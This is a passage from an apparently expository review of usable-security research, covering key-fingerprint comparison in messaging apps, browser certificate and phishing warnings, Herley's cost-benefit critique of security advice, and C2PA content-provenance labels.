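| Hexadecimal | 18e2 55fd b51b | 10.4% | 0.5% | 11.2 seconds |
| PGP word list | locale voyager waffle | 8.8% | 0.5% | 13.0 seconds |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | ddrf l7nv dpea | 8.5% | 2.6% | 10.2 seconds |
| Digits only | 2016 507 6420 | 6.3% | 0.3% | 10.6 seconds |
| Peerio word list | bates talking duke | 5.8% | 0.4% | 8.7 seconds |
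| Generated sentences | That lazy snow agrees upon our tall offer. | 3.0% | 1.5% | 12.3 seconds |

Participants missed less than a third as many forgeries when comparing sentences as when comparing hexadecimal strings. Sentences had a statistically significant advantage over every other format except the Peerio words, where the difference could be due to chance. Participants also found sentences easiest to compare, but they tended to consider the more complicated-looking formats more secure, although all six offered the same protection.

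The forgeries in this experiment were better than the ones in the calculation because they changed only eight of the 28 hexadecimal characters. In a typical fingerprint found with 2⁴⁹ tries, nearly all 16 of the middle characters would differ. By the same arithmetic, forgeries as good as the experiment's would take a few hundred thousand times as many tries to find. People who look at the whole string should therefore catch more of the forgeries found with 2⁴⁹ tries, but people who check only the ends would miss both kinds.

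Other features of the experiment probably made people seem better at catching forgeries than they are. One comparison in ten was a forgery, far more than anyone is likely to meet in daily life, and in a trial run people caught more forgeries when forgeries were more frequent. Participants also knew that their only task was to look for differences. Another 931 people dropped out, mostly after the first few comparisons, so those who finished may have been unusually patient. On the other hand, people who compare keys to protect real secrets have more at stake than people earning a small fee.

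Results can be far worse with other formats and conditions. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (2017), Tan and colleagues had 661 people compare fingerprints in eight formats, some of them pictures, under conditions meant to be realistic. In the best arrangement 6% of attacks succeeded, and in the worst 72% did. Pictures were quick and intuitive to compare, but some were much easier to forge than others. Having users pick the matching fingerprint from several choices had seemed promising, but it worked poorly.

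### Would people start without being told?

A better format protects only people who already compare fingerprints. Dechand and colleagues say they didn't test whether people are willing to compare them in practice, and they cite earlier work suggesting that people seldom are.

The other experiments don't settle the question either, because each gave participants some reason to begin. Whitten and Tygar asked for encrypted email, and Schröder and colleagues asked the students to verify Bob. In the first version of the 2017 study, participants heard that the app could help them confirm their friend's identity, yet only 14% of attempts succeeded. Participants did well with the redesigned Signal without training, but the app prompted them and they could earn a bonus.

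A trial run of the Vienna experiment came closest to a test with less prompting. Schröder and colleagues asked six people from their own research groups to "verify" their chat partner, without explaining Signal's features. None of the six reached the page with the keys, and their ideas of what "verify" meant varied widely. The researchers then added a short explanation of Signal and the hint about calling Bob into the room. Without that help, the students might well have done worse than seven out of 28.

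Even people who understand the authentication ceremony can find it hard to carry out. Fassl, a researcher at the German security research center CISPA, kept a diary of his own attempts over five months. He listed the contacts he still needed to authenticate and tried to work through them. According to innovations-report's *On the difficulties of performing authentication ceremonies*, planning gave him the most trouble, since he had to meet people and fit the ceremony into the conversation. He also forgot to do it, felt awkward about raising it and had to explain it to the other person. We can't tell from one man's diary how common these problems are, but neither clearer screens nor better fingerprints would have solved them. Comparing keys requires two people to care about it at the same time, unlike checking a padlock, which one person can do alone.

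*Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* (2021), a review of this research, argues that messaging companies should tell users plainly that they must either trust the company or take extra steps to authenticate each other. It asks companies to help at least the people most at risk, such as those in countries with weak free-speech protections. It urges researchers to look for ways to detect substituted keys automatically, which could make the ceremony unnecessary.

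## When do people heed certificate warnings?

Certificate warnings are active warnings, so users don't have to look for them. They should prevent the inattention that probably explains why none of the bank customers stopped when the padlock was missing. But users still have to decide whether a warning matters, and usually it doesn't.

### What sets off a warning

Each authority that a browser trusts has a root certificate stored on the user's device. The authority typically uses its root to sign an intermediate certificate, which it then uses to sign websites' certificates. The browser tries to trace a site's certificate back to a root through this chain. It also checks that the certificate names the right site and that today falls within its validity period.

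An attacker who intercepts the connection normally fails these checks, but so does an honest site whose administrator forgot to renew its certificate. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) looked for the causes of 361 million certificate errors that volunteers' copies of Chrome reported to Google over a year. Their rules found at least one cause for 63% of the reports. About half of those errors were the website's fault, and the rest came from the user's device or network. The table gives the share of all reports with each cause.

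| Cause | Windows | Mac | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device's clock is wrong | 33.5% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| The site doesn't send its intermediate certificates | 1.3% | 4.8% | 35.8% |
| The certificate names a different site | 11.7% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| No trusted authority stands behind the certificate | 6.1% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| The certificate is out of date | 4.2% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| An office or school filter intercepts the traffic, and the device lacks the filter's root certificate | 6.6% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
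| A network's login page intercepts the traffic | 0.9% | 5.5% | 2.1% |

A wrong clock makes a good certificate look expired or not yet valid. Nearly all the wrong clocks were slow, so errors on Windows spiked in September 2016 when Google put some newly issued certificates into use at short notice. The researchers don't know why so many clocks are wrong, but they suspect dying batteries, malware and people who set the clock back to get around a software license or cheat in a game.

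The table understates how many certificate errors login pages in hotels and airports cause, because a network that blocks users until they log in usually blocks the error report too. The researchers examined 100 unclassified reports by hand and found that 22 came from login pages.

Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites with the most reports of server errors. Acer and colleagues found this alarming because people learn to click through warnings on sites where they pay their taxes.

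These reports can't show how often real attacks happen, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report. But Chrome users were seeing hundreds of millions of harmless certificate warnings a month, so attacks must have caused only a very small share of all warnings.

Browsers also show full-page warnings about malware and phishing, which look much like certificate warnings but are far more reliable. Chrome and Firefox base these warnings on a list of dangerous sites that Google maintains. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the list's false alarm rate as negligible. Ignoring a phishing warning is therefore almost certainly a mistake, whereas a person who ignores a certificate warning probably isn't in danger.

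### Does interrupting people work?

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared active phishing warnings with a passive one. Sixty people took part in what they believed was a study of online shopping. Each used their own credit card to buy paper clips from Amazon and something cheap from eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter told them to check their email for a confirmation. They also found a forged message saying the order would be canceled unless they followed a link. All but two followed at least one of these links.

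Participants then saw different warnings depending on the browser they normally used. Firefox 2 dimmed the forged page and laid a warning over it, with a choice between leaving and continuing. Internet Explorer 7 had two warnings, a full page that recommended closing the site and a small box that offered no choices or advice. A control group with older browsers saw no warning.

In the control group, all nine people who followed a link entered their login details, as did nine of the ten who got the small box. Nine of the 19 people who reached Internet Explorer's full-page warning entered their details, and none of the 20 who reached Firefox's did.

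The small box was almost useless. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the person had started typing by then, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people missed it on at least one forged site.

Firefox's phishing warning and Internet Explorer's full-page one both stopped the user, so interruption can't explain why Firefox's did so much better, but familiarity may. Internet Explorer used a very similar page for expired certificates and other certificate errors, and half the people who saw its phishing warning said they recognized it, compared with a fifth of those who saw Firefox's. People who recognized a warning were less likely to read all of it and more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one participant said. Another said the page had been a false alarm every time they had seen it before. Ignoring the page was a sensible response to certificate warnings,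 but these people also ignored the version that Internet Explorer reserved for confirmed phishing sites.

The groups were small. People had also chosen their own browsers, so Firefox's users may have been more careful. The researchers found no significant differences in age, gender, time spent online or volume of email.

Some people stayed safe without understanding the threat. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning without reading it and clicked the link in the email again, four or five times, before concluding that the site was broken. About a third of the people who heeded a warning still thought that Amazon or eBay had sent the email and that they would now lose their order. Egelman and colleagues recommend designing warnings so that people who don't read them still end up leaving the site.

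### From the laboratory to 25 million real warnings

Most participants clicked through certificate warnings in a 2009 laboratory study, *Crying Wolf* by Sunshine and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt summarize. The 100 participants saw the warnings while looking up information online. At their own bank's site, 90% of Firefox 2 users, 90% of Internet Explorer 7 users and 55% of Firefox 3 users clicked through. The rates were slightly higher at a university library's site, at 95%, 100% and 60% respectively. Firefox 3 had a newer and more complicated warning, which some participants found so hard to get past that they asked to use another browser.

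Sotirakopoulos and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a more representative group and got similar results: 80% clicked through the warning in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7. When asked why, 46% said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Sotirakopoulos concluded that both experiments had exaggerated how often people ignore warnings. Patrick had made much the same criticism of the bank study.

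By then many security experts had stopped expecting users to make secure choices. Felten and McGraw had written that people offered a choice between security and dancing pigs would take the pigs every time. Akhawe and Felt tested this view by recording how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, using statistics that some users agree to share with the browsers' makers. The table shows how often people clicked through the warnings.

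| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. They usually obeyed the malware and phishing warnings, which are nearly always right, so the belief that everyone clicks through is wrong at least for those. Unlike the participants in the laboratory studies, these people had no experimental task to finish and nobody watching them. But the warnings had also improved since those studies, so we can't tell how much of the difference in behavior comes from the setting. In the bank login experiment, only 36% of the people using their own accounts went past the certificate warning, close to Firefox's 33%, which suggests that the setting matters.

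But the sixth warning, Chrome's certificate warning, made up about two-thirds of the sample. At the rates in the table, users clicked through roughly half of all the warnings in the study. Whether users looked attentive or careless therefore depended largely on whether one counted kinds of warning or individual warnings.

A high click-through rate is also harder to interpret for certificate warnings, because some of them are false. An engineer who clicks through the warning on her company's test server, knowing that the company never bought a certificate for it, has made the right decision. Akhawe and Felt still wanted the rate to be near zero, because they thought browsers should eliminate false warnings and people should obey the rest.

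### Why Chrome's rate was twice Firefox's

Design explains part of the 37-point gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings. Firefox's page had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. But Akhawe and Felt also found causes unrelated to how people reacted to the page.

By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a bad certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit, so the same behavior could produce different click-through rates. Suppose someone sees warnings on two sites, turns back at the first and continues to the second on nine visits. Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, a rate of 50%. Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%.

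Chrome also blocked users from bypassing certificate errors on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Those errors didn't count toward its rate, although people would probably have been most careful on those sites. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. When Chrome later showed some users a version of Firefox's warning, 44% heeded it, compared with about 30% for Chrome's own. The warning's design therefore explained between a third and a half of the gap.

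The number of clicks needed to get past a warning seems to have mattered less than one would expect. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks and Chrome's took one, and people went past Chrome's more often. But people also went past Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. About 85% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide when the warning appears and rarely change their minds as they click through.

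Technical knowledge didn't make people more likely to heed warnings. Among Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, 34.8% clicked through Firefox's phishing warning, compared with 8.9% of Windows users. Linux users have less malware to worry about, but Linux doesn't protect them from a forged login page. In Egelman's experiment, the more experienced users of Internet Explorer were also more likely to ignore the warnings.

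People's trust in a site also affected whether they heeded warnings about it. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning ranged from 11% to 25% depending on the week. Akhawe and Felt think this is because Chrome warned people away from a well-known site if it loaded even one advertisement from a dangerous address, and people who knew the site didn't believe the warning. (Firefox silently blocked the advertisement instead.) In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi (2014) found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited.

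### A warning that people obeyed without understanding

Google then set out to improve Chrome's certificate warning, as described in *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015). (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) The team wanted people to understand the warning or, failing that, to turn back.

They took understanding to mean knowing three things. The attacker is on the network between the user and the site, so the site itself may be honest. The attacker can read or alter the user's data on that one site, but not, for example, the files on the user's computer. A warning is more likely to be real on a well-run site, such as a bank's, than on a poorly run one, because a bank seldom makes mistakes with its certificates.

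The old page was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and discussed "security credentials" and the computer's operating system. The new title was "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages and credit cards. A standard formula put the old text at an eleventh-grade reading level and the new text below seventh grade.

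The researchers tested the new text, the old text and those of three other browsers on Americans who answered a question in order to read an article online, and collected 7,537 answers. Asked what might happen if they ignored the error while checking email, 49% of those who saw the new text correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", compared with 38% of those who saw the old text. Even the higher figure is about what guessing between two answers would produce. Asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the error at a bank's site, just 18% chose the correct answer, bank statements, with either text. More than 60% chose "All of the above", which wrongly included the documents on their own computer.

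People did better on false alarms. Whatever warning text they saw, they rated an attack as more likely to succeed when they were paying bills than when they were watching movies. In earlier interviews, some people believed the opposite, that they could ignore a warning on a bank's site because banks have good security.

The respondents faced no danger and may have answered in a hurry. But people hurry past real warnings too, and Chrome users made half their decisions within about two seconds.

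A field experiment followed in the summer of 2014, in which test versions of Chrome showed each user one of four warnings.

| Text | Design | Heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The simpler text alone added about one percentage point, and the new design added another 26. In the old design, the buttons for leaving and continuing looked equally important. The new design made the button for leaving bright blue, the color Google uses elsewhere for the main action on a page. The way to continue was a plain gray link that appeared only after people clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", because even someone who reads nothing can see which choice the designers recommend.

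The researchers suggest several reasons why hiding the risky link works. Finding it takes effort, people may take the hiding itself as advice, and the extra step keeps them looking at the warning a little longer, which gives undecided people time to think. The experiment can't separate these effects from one another or from that of the blue button, since all of them changed together. In earlier studies, hiding the risky choice raised adherence by 2% to 15%, depending on how much work the extra steps involved, so hiding it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

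When Google released the gray version to everyone in August 2014, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%, a large change for a new layout. The increase doesn't mean that people made better decisions. The researchers couldn't tell which warnings were caused by attacks. Some of the additional people who turned back were protected, but probably far more were kept from a harmless site. A design that pushes everyone to turn back can't help anyone tell an attack from a false alarm, and Felt and colleagues were plainly disappointed that they had achieved only their second aim.

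Such a design may also lead people who can't find the link to open the site in another browser, which Chrome would record as a warning heeded. Felt and colleagues watched for complaints and saw none from people who couldn't find the link. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* reports surveys in which 10% to 11.3% of people who saw a Chrome warning said they would try another browser, compared with 4.7% to 8.5% of those who saw Firefox's redesigned warning. The surveys recorded only what people said they would do, but they suggest that browsers' figures overstate adherence a little.

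### Seeing the same warning again

Habituation can weaken even a well-designed warning. Egelman and colleagues describe an earlier study of Windows dialog boxes in which people stopped reading a message after they had seen it several times. They also ignored a similar message that appeared in another situation. Only a message that looked more urgent regained their attention. Habituation seems to have had the same effect on the people who mistook Internet Explorer's phishing warning for a certificate warning.

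Real browsing shows similar signs. Chrome users went past the most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, more often and more quickly than any other.

| Error | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | Clicked through | Time by which about half had decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

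Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue. They also mention a different explanation for the click-through rates. A site with an untrusted certificate shows the same warning on every visit, so its regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked recently and surprises people. A regular visitor who made up her mind long ago has no reason to read the warning again. She may click through as quickly as someone who no longer pays attention to any warnings, so the timings can't distinguish them. But only the second person would also ignore a warning on a site she had never seen before.

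At least some people were paying attention. When Firefox offered to remember their decision to accept a bad certificate, 21% unticked the box, perhaps because they still doubted the site. But hardly anyone looked for an explanation. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" in 1.6% of cases, and nobody opened the technical details in a sample of about 11,000 Firefox warnings.

If habituation is the problem, people should heed a redesigned warning when it is new and then heed it less over time. Felt and colleagues checked for this decline in Chrome and found that people heeded the redesigned warning 62% of the time just after its release and 61% of the time several months later. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings. Novelty therefore can't have been the main reason for the warning's success. However, most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so they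 may have seen the new one only a few times in that period. We can therefore learn little from this result about messages that appear many times a day, as they can when an AI agent asks for approval of each action it takes.

For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just as they encountered real warnings while browsing. Users gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning, and these depended on the situation. No single failure, including habituation, stood out as the main one, which fits with how rarely people saw the warnings. However, surveys are poor at detecting habituation, because a person who closes a page by reflex may well come up with a reason when asked.

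One remedy is to make serious warnings look different from minor ones, as Egelman and colleagues recommended after their experiment. Chrome's designers followed this advice and kept the red background for malware and phishing warnings.

Another approach is to make people slow down. Felt and colleagues cite work by Bravo-Lillo and others, who added small hurdles to software installation dialogs and found that people made better decisions about what to install. The hurdles kept the message in front of people slightly longer. That may be why they helped when the third click in Firefox's certificate warning apparently did not, since that click came after most people had decided. But hurdles also delay everyone at every false alarm.

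### Warnings that name the fault

Acer and colleagues tried to prevent false alarms by fixing their causes. When Chrome could detect that a wrong clock had caused the error, it replaced the general warning about attackers with a page that identified the problem and told the user to correct the clock. Users could not click through this page. In 53% of the reports from it, the user had changed the clock by at least six hours before leaving the page, compared with 3.9% of reports where a wrong clock had led to the general warning.

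The two groups weren't quite alike. Chrome detected a wrong clock by comparing it with the date on which that copy of the browser was built, so it tended to miss smaller errors, which users are also less likely to notice. People who got the general warning could also bypass it without fixing the clock. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to attribute to anything but the clock warning itself. Unlike the general warning, it gave people a true explanation and something they could do about the problem.

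At first Chrome recognized only 68% of the errors caused by wrong clocks. Its developers then made the browser get the correct time from a Google server whenever a certificate's dates seemed wrong, which raised the figure to 96% in a trial.

For login pages, the researchers gave Chrome a list of certificates that hotel and airport networks commonly use, so that it could show a login prompt instead of an attack warning. They handled some other errors without involving the user. On Android, Chrome began to fetch missing intermediate certificates automatically, and the share of errors caused by missing intermediates fell from 36% to 3%. The researchers expected their changes to eliminate about a quarter of all certificate warnings in Chrome.

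Each of these exceptions needed care because an attacker can disguise an interception as an innocent fault. If people could have clicked through the friendlier page about the clock, attackers would have had a reason to trigger it.

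## Is ignoring a security signal a reasonable choice?

Chrome's engineers worked to remove false alarms so that people would take certificate warnings seriously. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley had argued that it was sensible to ignore such warnings and much other security advice.

Following security advice takes everyone effort every day, whether or not they are ever attacked. The harm it prevents would have fallen on a few people, and often mostly on their banks. Herley notes that American banks generally refunded money stolen online. Federal rules also capped a customer's loss at $50 if she reported it within two days, even if she had written her PIN on her card. Economists call a burden on people outside a transaction an externality, and Herley thought the largest externality of online crime was the time everyone else spent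 trying to avoid it.

### A minute a day

One of his calculations concerns the advice to read web addresses carefully to spot phishing sites. He assumes that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year, that each victim spends 10 hours recovering, and that reading addresses takes a minute a day.

The average user then loses 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes a year, to phishing. Reading addresses takes 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times as much time as it would save even if it prevented every attack. Herley also values the time of 180 million American adults at twice the minimum wage. At that rate, phishing cost its victims $96 million a year in time, while the advice would have cost $15.9 billion if everyone had followed it. He put the money stolen at another $60 million, which barely changes the comparison.

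The minute a day is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose someone reads the address only when an email leads her to a login page, and that she does this once a week for two seconds. She spends 104 seconds a year, less than the 2.22 minutes (133 seconds) that the average user loses to phishing, so a check that always worked would be worth her time. But only 13% of the people in Thompson and colleagues' test correctly read a misleading address. If she did no better, her 104 seconds of checking would save her about 17 seconds a year. Herley's case against constant vigilance is therefore very strong, but an occasional check can be worthwhile for someone who knows how to do it.

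### What a warning is worth

A warning asks for effort only when software suspects something, so its value depends on how often the software is right. Let p be the base rate, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless cases that set off a warning. Out of all cases, a share p·h are bad and set off a warning, and a share (1−p)·f are harmless and set one off anyway. The chance that a given warning is real is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

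P(bad | warning) = p·h / (p·h + (1−p)·f)

Suppose that 1 page visit in 10,000 is an attack, and that the software catches every attack but wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless visits. In a million visits, the 100 attacks would produce 100 warnings, and the 999,900 harmless visits would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1 in 100 warnings would be real.

Suppose also that heeding a real warning saves a user 10 hours, which is Herley's figure, and that heeding a false one wastes 10 minutes. The last two columns of the table show the total hours users gain or lose over a million visits.

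| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real | Net hours if half of warnings are heeded | Net hours if all are heeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% | −333 | −667 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% | +417 | +833 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% | +492 | +983 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 91% | +499 | +998 |

A louder warning moves people from the fourth column to the fifth. In the first row, that doubles their losses because they now stop for thousands more false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 turns the loss into a gain, even if nobody changes their behavior. People would probably also heed the warning more often once it was usually worth heeding.

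Security engineers ran into this problem with software that watches networks for break-ins. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate limits how well such software can perform. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are.

However, a warning can be wrong 99 times in 100 and still be worth heeding. If a false alarm wasted one minute instead of ten, users in the first row who heeded every warning would save a net 833 hours. At these rates, stopping is worthwhile whenever an attack would do more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. Herley's case against certificate warnings therefore depends on a stronger premise, that real attacks almost never trigger them. He made this claim, writing that he knew of no evidence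 that a certificate error had saved a single user from harm, "anywhere, ever".

### A limited budget for compliance

Herley's calculations treat each piece of advice separately, but people receive a great deal of it. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and, as they saw them, to the company. They tolerated a certain amount of trouble, and beyond that they complied less. Beautement and colleagues called this limit the compliance budget and urged companies to manage it as they would a financial budget.

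In her slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse lists what employees see as the burdens of security: physical and mental effort, delays, having to restart a task, and the risk of getting into trouble. The perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and it adds up over all their security tasks. Her examples include people who spent 30 minutes a day logging in, and people who used "mouse-jigglers" and dipping-bird toys to stop their screens from locking.

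If this is right, a good warning can fail because of bad ones elsewhere. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme, 2011) argues that every false alarm or unnecessary prompt leaves less of the user's attention for everyone else who needs it. The company that adds a prompt doesn't bear that loss, so it has little reason to hold back.

Seventeen interviews can't show where the limit lies, or whether effort spent on one task makes people less careful with the next. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of 126 employees' reasons for breaking security rules, also pointed to conflict with productive work. But both studies relied on people's own explanations, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that you were busy than to admit that you didn't think about security.

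### Testing the argument

An average can hide catastrophic losses. Herley answers that experts warn about the worst case while users experience the average one. With 0.37% of users falling victim each year, a victim loses 270 times as much as the average user. Even if one victim in a thousand lost 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work, the average loss per victim in his phishing calculation would rise from 10 hours to 30, and following the advice for a minute a day would still take 55 times as much time as it could save.

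But people reasonably pay more than their average loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they insure their houses. Risks also differ greatly from one person to the next. Herley himself stressed this a few years later in *More is Not the Answer*, noting that the same browser warnings protect investment accounts worth millions and accounts worth a few hundred dollars. Some harms also can't be refunded, such as the police reading a dissident's messages.

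One person's lapse can also harm others. Herley mentions in the same article that the theft of master keys from the security company RSA began when an employee clicked on a malicious link. Checking links may not have been worth that employee's time, but it would have been worth it to RSA and its customers. The phishing calculation covers victims' time and can also account for the banks' losses, but it leaves out this kind of harm to others.

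The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed Herley's argument in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), but a reader objected in the comments that if people stopped guarding against phishing, it would become more profitable and so more common. The 0.37% figure comes from a world in which many people take some care, so it could rise if everyone took Herley's view.

The same objection applies to certificate warnings, and Herley himself provides evidence for it. He notes that phishers in 2009 almost never used certificates, because they would rather go without one than risk triggering a warning. Certificate warnings may therefore rarely coincide with real attacks partly because they deter attackers, and that deterrent would weaken if everyone clicked through. Herley accepts that certificates are still needed despite the false alarms, but he doesn't count deterred attacks as a benefit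 of the warnings in his calculations.

A more basic problem is that people can't weigh a risk they don't know about. The bank customers who logged in without the padlock didn't report noticing that it was gone, so they can hardly have decided to ignore it. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) cites an experiment by Christin and colleagues in which 43% of people were willing to run an unknown program for a dollar.

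Herley replies that where nobody can force users to take a precaution, their judgment is "the final court of appeal", and complaints that they don't understand are a distraction. This is good advice for persuading users, but it doesn't show that their judgment is correct, and he allows that it may not be. In 2009 he also credited the "wisdom of the crowd" with discovering that ignoring some threats does little harm. But crowds can learn this only about harms they notice. If someone sees one warning a month and one in a hundred is real, she will wait more than eight years on average for a real one. She may never find out if an attacker then copies her messages.

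Redmiles and colleagues tested how well people choose when they do know the risk. They set up a simulated bank where online workers could keep up to $5 of real money, and told each worker the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account: 1%, 20% or 50%. Workers could choose to protect the account with a code sent to their phone at each login, and they knew whether the code worked 50% or 90% of the time. The researchers called a choice rational if it was worth more than the alternative after counting the worker's time at $4.97 an hour.

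Of the 125 workers who finished the first round, 48% chose rationally, as did 58% of the 107 who finished a second. In the first round, 63% did so at the highest risk, where the code was always worth using. At the lowest risk, the code was worth at most 4.5 cents, and only 33% made the rational choice to do without it. So most of the mistakes at low risk came from too much caution, the opposite of what one would expect from lazy users. By these figures, about as many people used the code at a 1% risk as at 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that people facing a higher risk were more likely to use it. A few dollars in a pretend bank may not tell us much about real savings, but clear odds alone evidently didn't lead people to choose rationally with any reliability.

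Real-world behavior only partly fits Herley's account. As he would predict, people heed the reliable phishing and malware warnings more often than certificate warnings. But Chrome's redesign led many more people to heed certificate warnings, although the danger was the same and ignoring them took only slightly more work. People who were carefully weighing the danger against the effort should not have changed their minds so easily.

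### Blame and training

Scolding people for ignoring a signal is unlikely to help, whether they ignore it because it isn't worth their time or because they never noticed it. Sasse and Rashid, in *Human Factors Knowledge Area*, reject the common description of users as the "weakest link". They mainly blame designers who treat people as components that a policy can control and who forget that security has to be usable to work.

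Training takes up users' time, as other security advice does. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees gives each of them an hour of phishing training a year. At Herley's rates, 3.7 of them would fall for phishing and lose 37 hours in total, so the training would take 1,000 hours to save at most 37. It could still be worthwhile if it prevented one serious breach of the company's systems. The employer would then have good reason to want the training, even though employees would have good reason to resent it.

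Some companies also use training to avoid fixing the real problem. *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024) reports interviews with security awareness managers. One had realized that communication couldn't repair a broken security process, and now worked with the security team to find out why things went wrong. Another said of the burden on staff, "as an awareness manager, I don't really care." *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of the research, finds that persuasion has limited effect when rules get in the way of people's work, and that frustrated employees start to discount awareness campaigns. But it also finds that employees comply more where the company visibly takes security seriously.

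Herley ended his 2009 paper by noting that he had not concluded people should ignore all security advice. He wanted experts to measure how often each attack succeeds, rank their advice by importance, drop what no longer helps and aim the rest at the people most at risk. Redmiles and colleagues illustrate this targeting with made-up risks. Suppose a quarter of the workers on an online marketplace have weak passwords and face a 20% risk of a break-in each year, while the others face 1%. For every 1,000 workers, making everyone use login codes would cost $126 a week more than it saved, but the group would gain $96 if only those who stood to benefit used them.

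In *More is Not the Answer*, Herley added that new advice should be "effort-neutral", meaning that anyone who asks users for more attention should also name something users can stop doing. Experts seldom volunteer to drop anything, and Herley argued in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that this is because nobody can prove a precaution unnecessary. An attack can prove that a precaution was not enough, but nobody can show that a system without it is secure. He said in an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), that this was why experts had taken decades to discover how much of their password advice was wrong.

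## Do provenance and AI labels help people judge what they see?

A provenance label shows where a picture, video or recording came from, how it was edited or whether AI made it. Reading a label takes almost no time, so Herley's complaint about the time it takes to follow security advice hardly applies. But a label is useful only if people judge better with it than without it. People do need help with such judgments. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cite a meta-analysis in which people were not significantly better than chance at detecting deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures, videos or recordings realistic enough to pass for real ones.

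### How a picture gets a signature

Many of these labels rely on C2PA, a technical standard named after the industry group that writes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft take part in the group. The standard's records, known as Content Credentials, use the same kind of digital signature as website certificates. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work.

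When a camera that supports the standard takes a picture, it writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as the camera model and the time. It adds a hash of the picture, a short string that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the picture, and signs the manifest with a private key. An AI image generator can do the same and include a statement that AI made the picture. Editing software can add a record of each edit.

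A website that supports the standard then automatically checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is on a trusted list. It also recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If everything matches, the site can show a mark, such as the letters "Cr" or a note that AI made the picture.

A successful check establishes who signed the statements and that the picture hasn't changed since, but not that the statements are accurate or that the picture shows what its caption claims. A camera signs photographs of staged and real riots alike. The certificate behind the browser padlock had similar limits, but many people thought the padlock meant the site was honest.

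Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the visible picture but not the manifest attached to the file, and some social media sites remove the manifest during upload. A missing credential therefore reveals very little. As a backup, software can hide a watermark, a pattern of changes too slight to see, in the picture itself. Watermarks survive most uploads and can hold a number that links to a stored copy of the manifest. But watermark detectors make mistakes, and Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to remove or undermine every current method. Malicious users can also make fakes with open-source models that add no credentials.

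### Flaws in the standard

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analyzed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA standard, along with cameras and checking software that use it. By their account, the standard's only security guarantees are that checking software will detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the credentials protect. They concluded that the standard meets neither guarantee.

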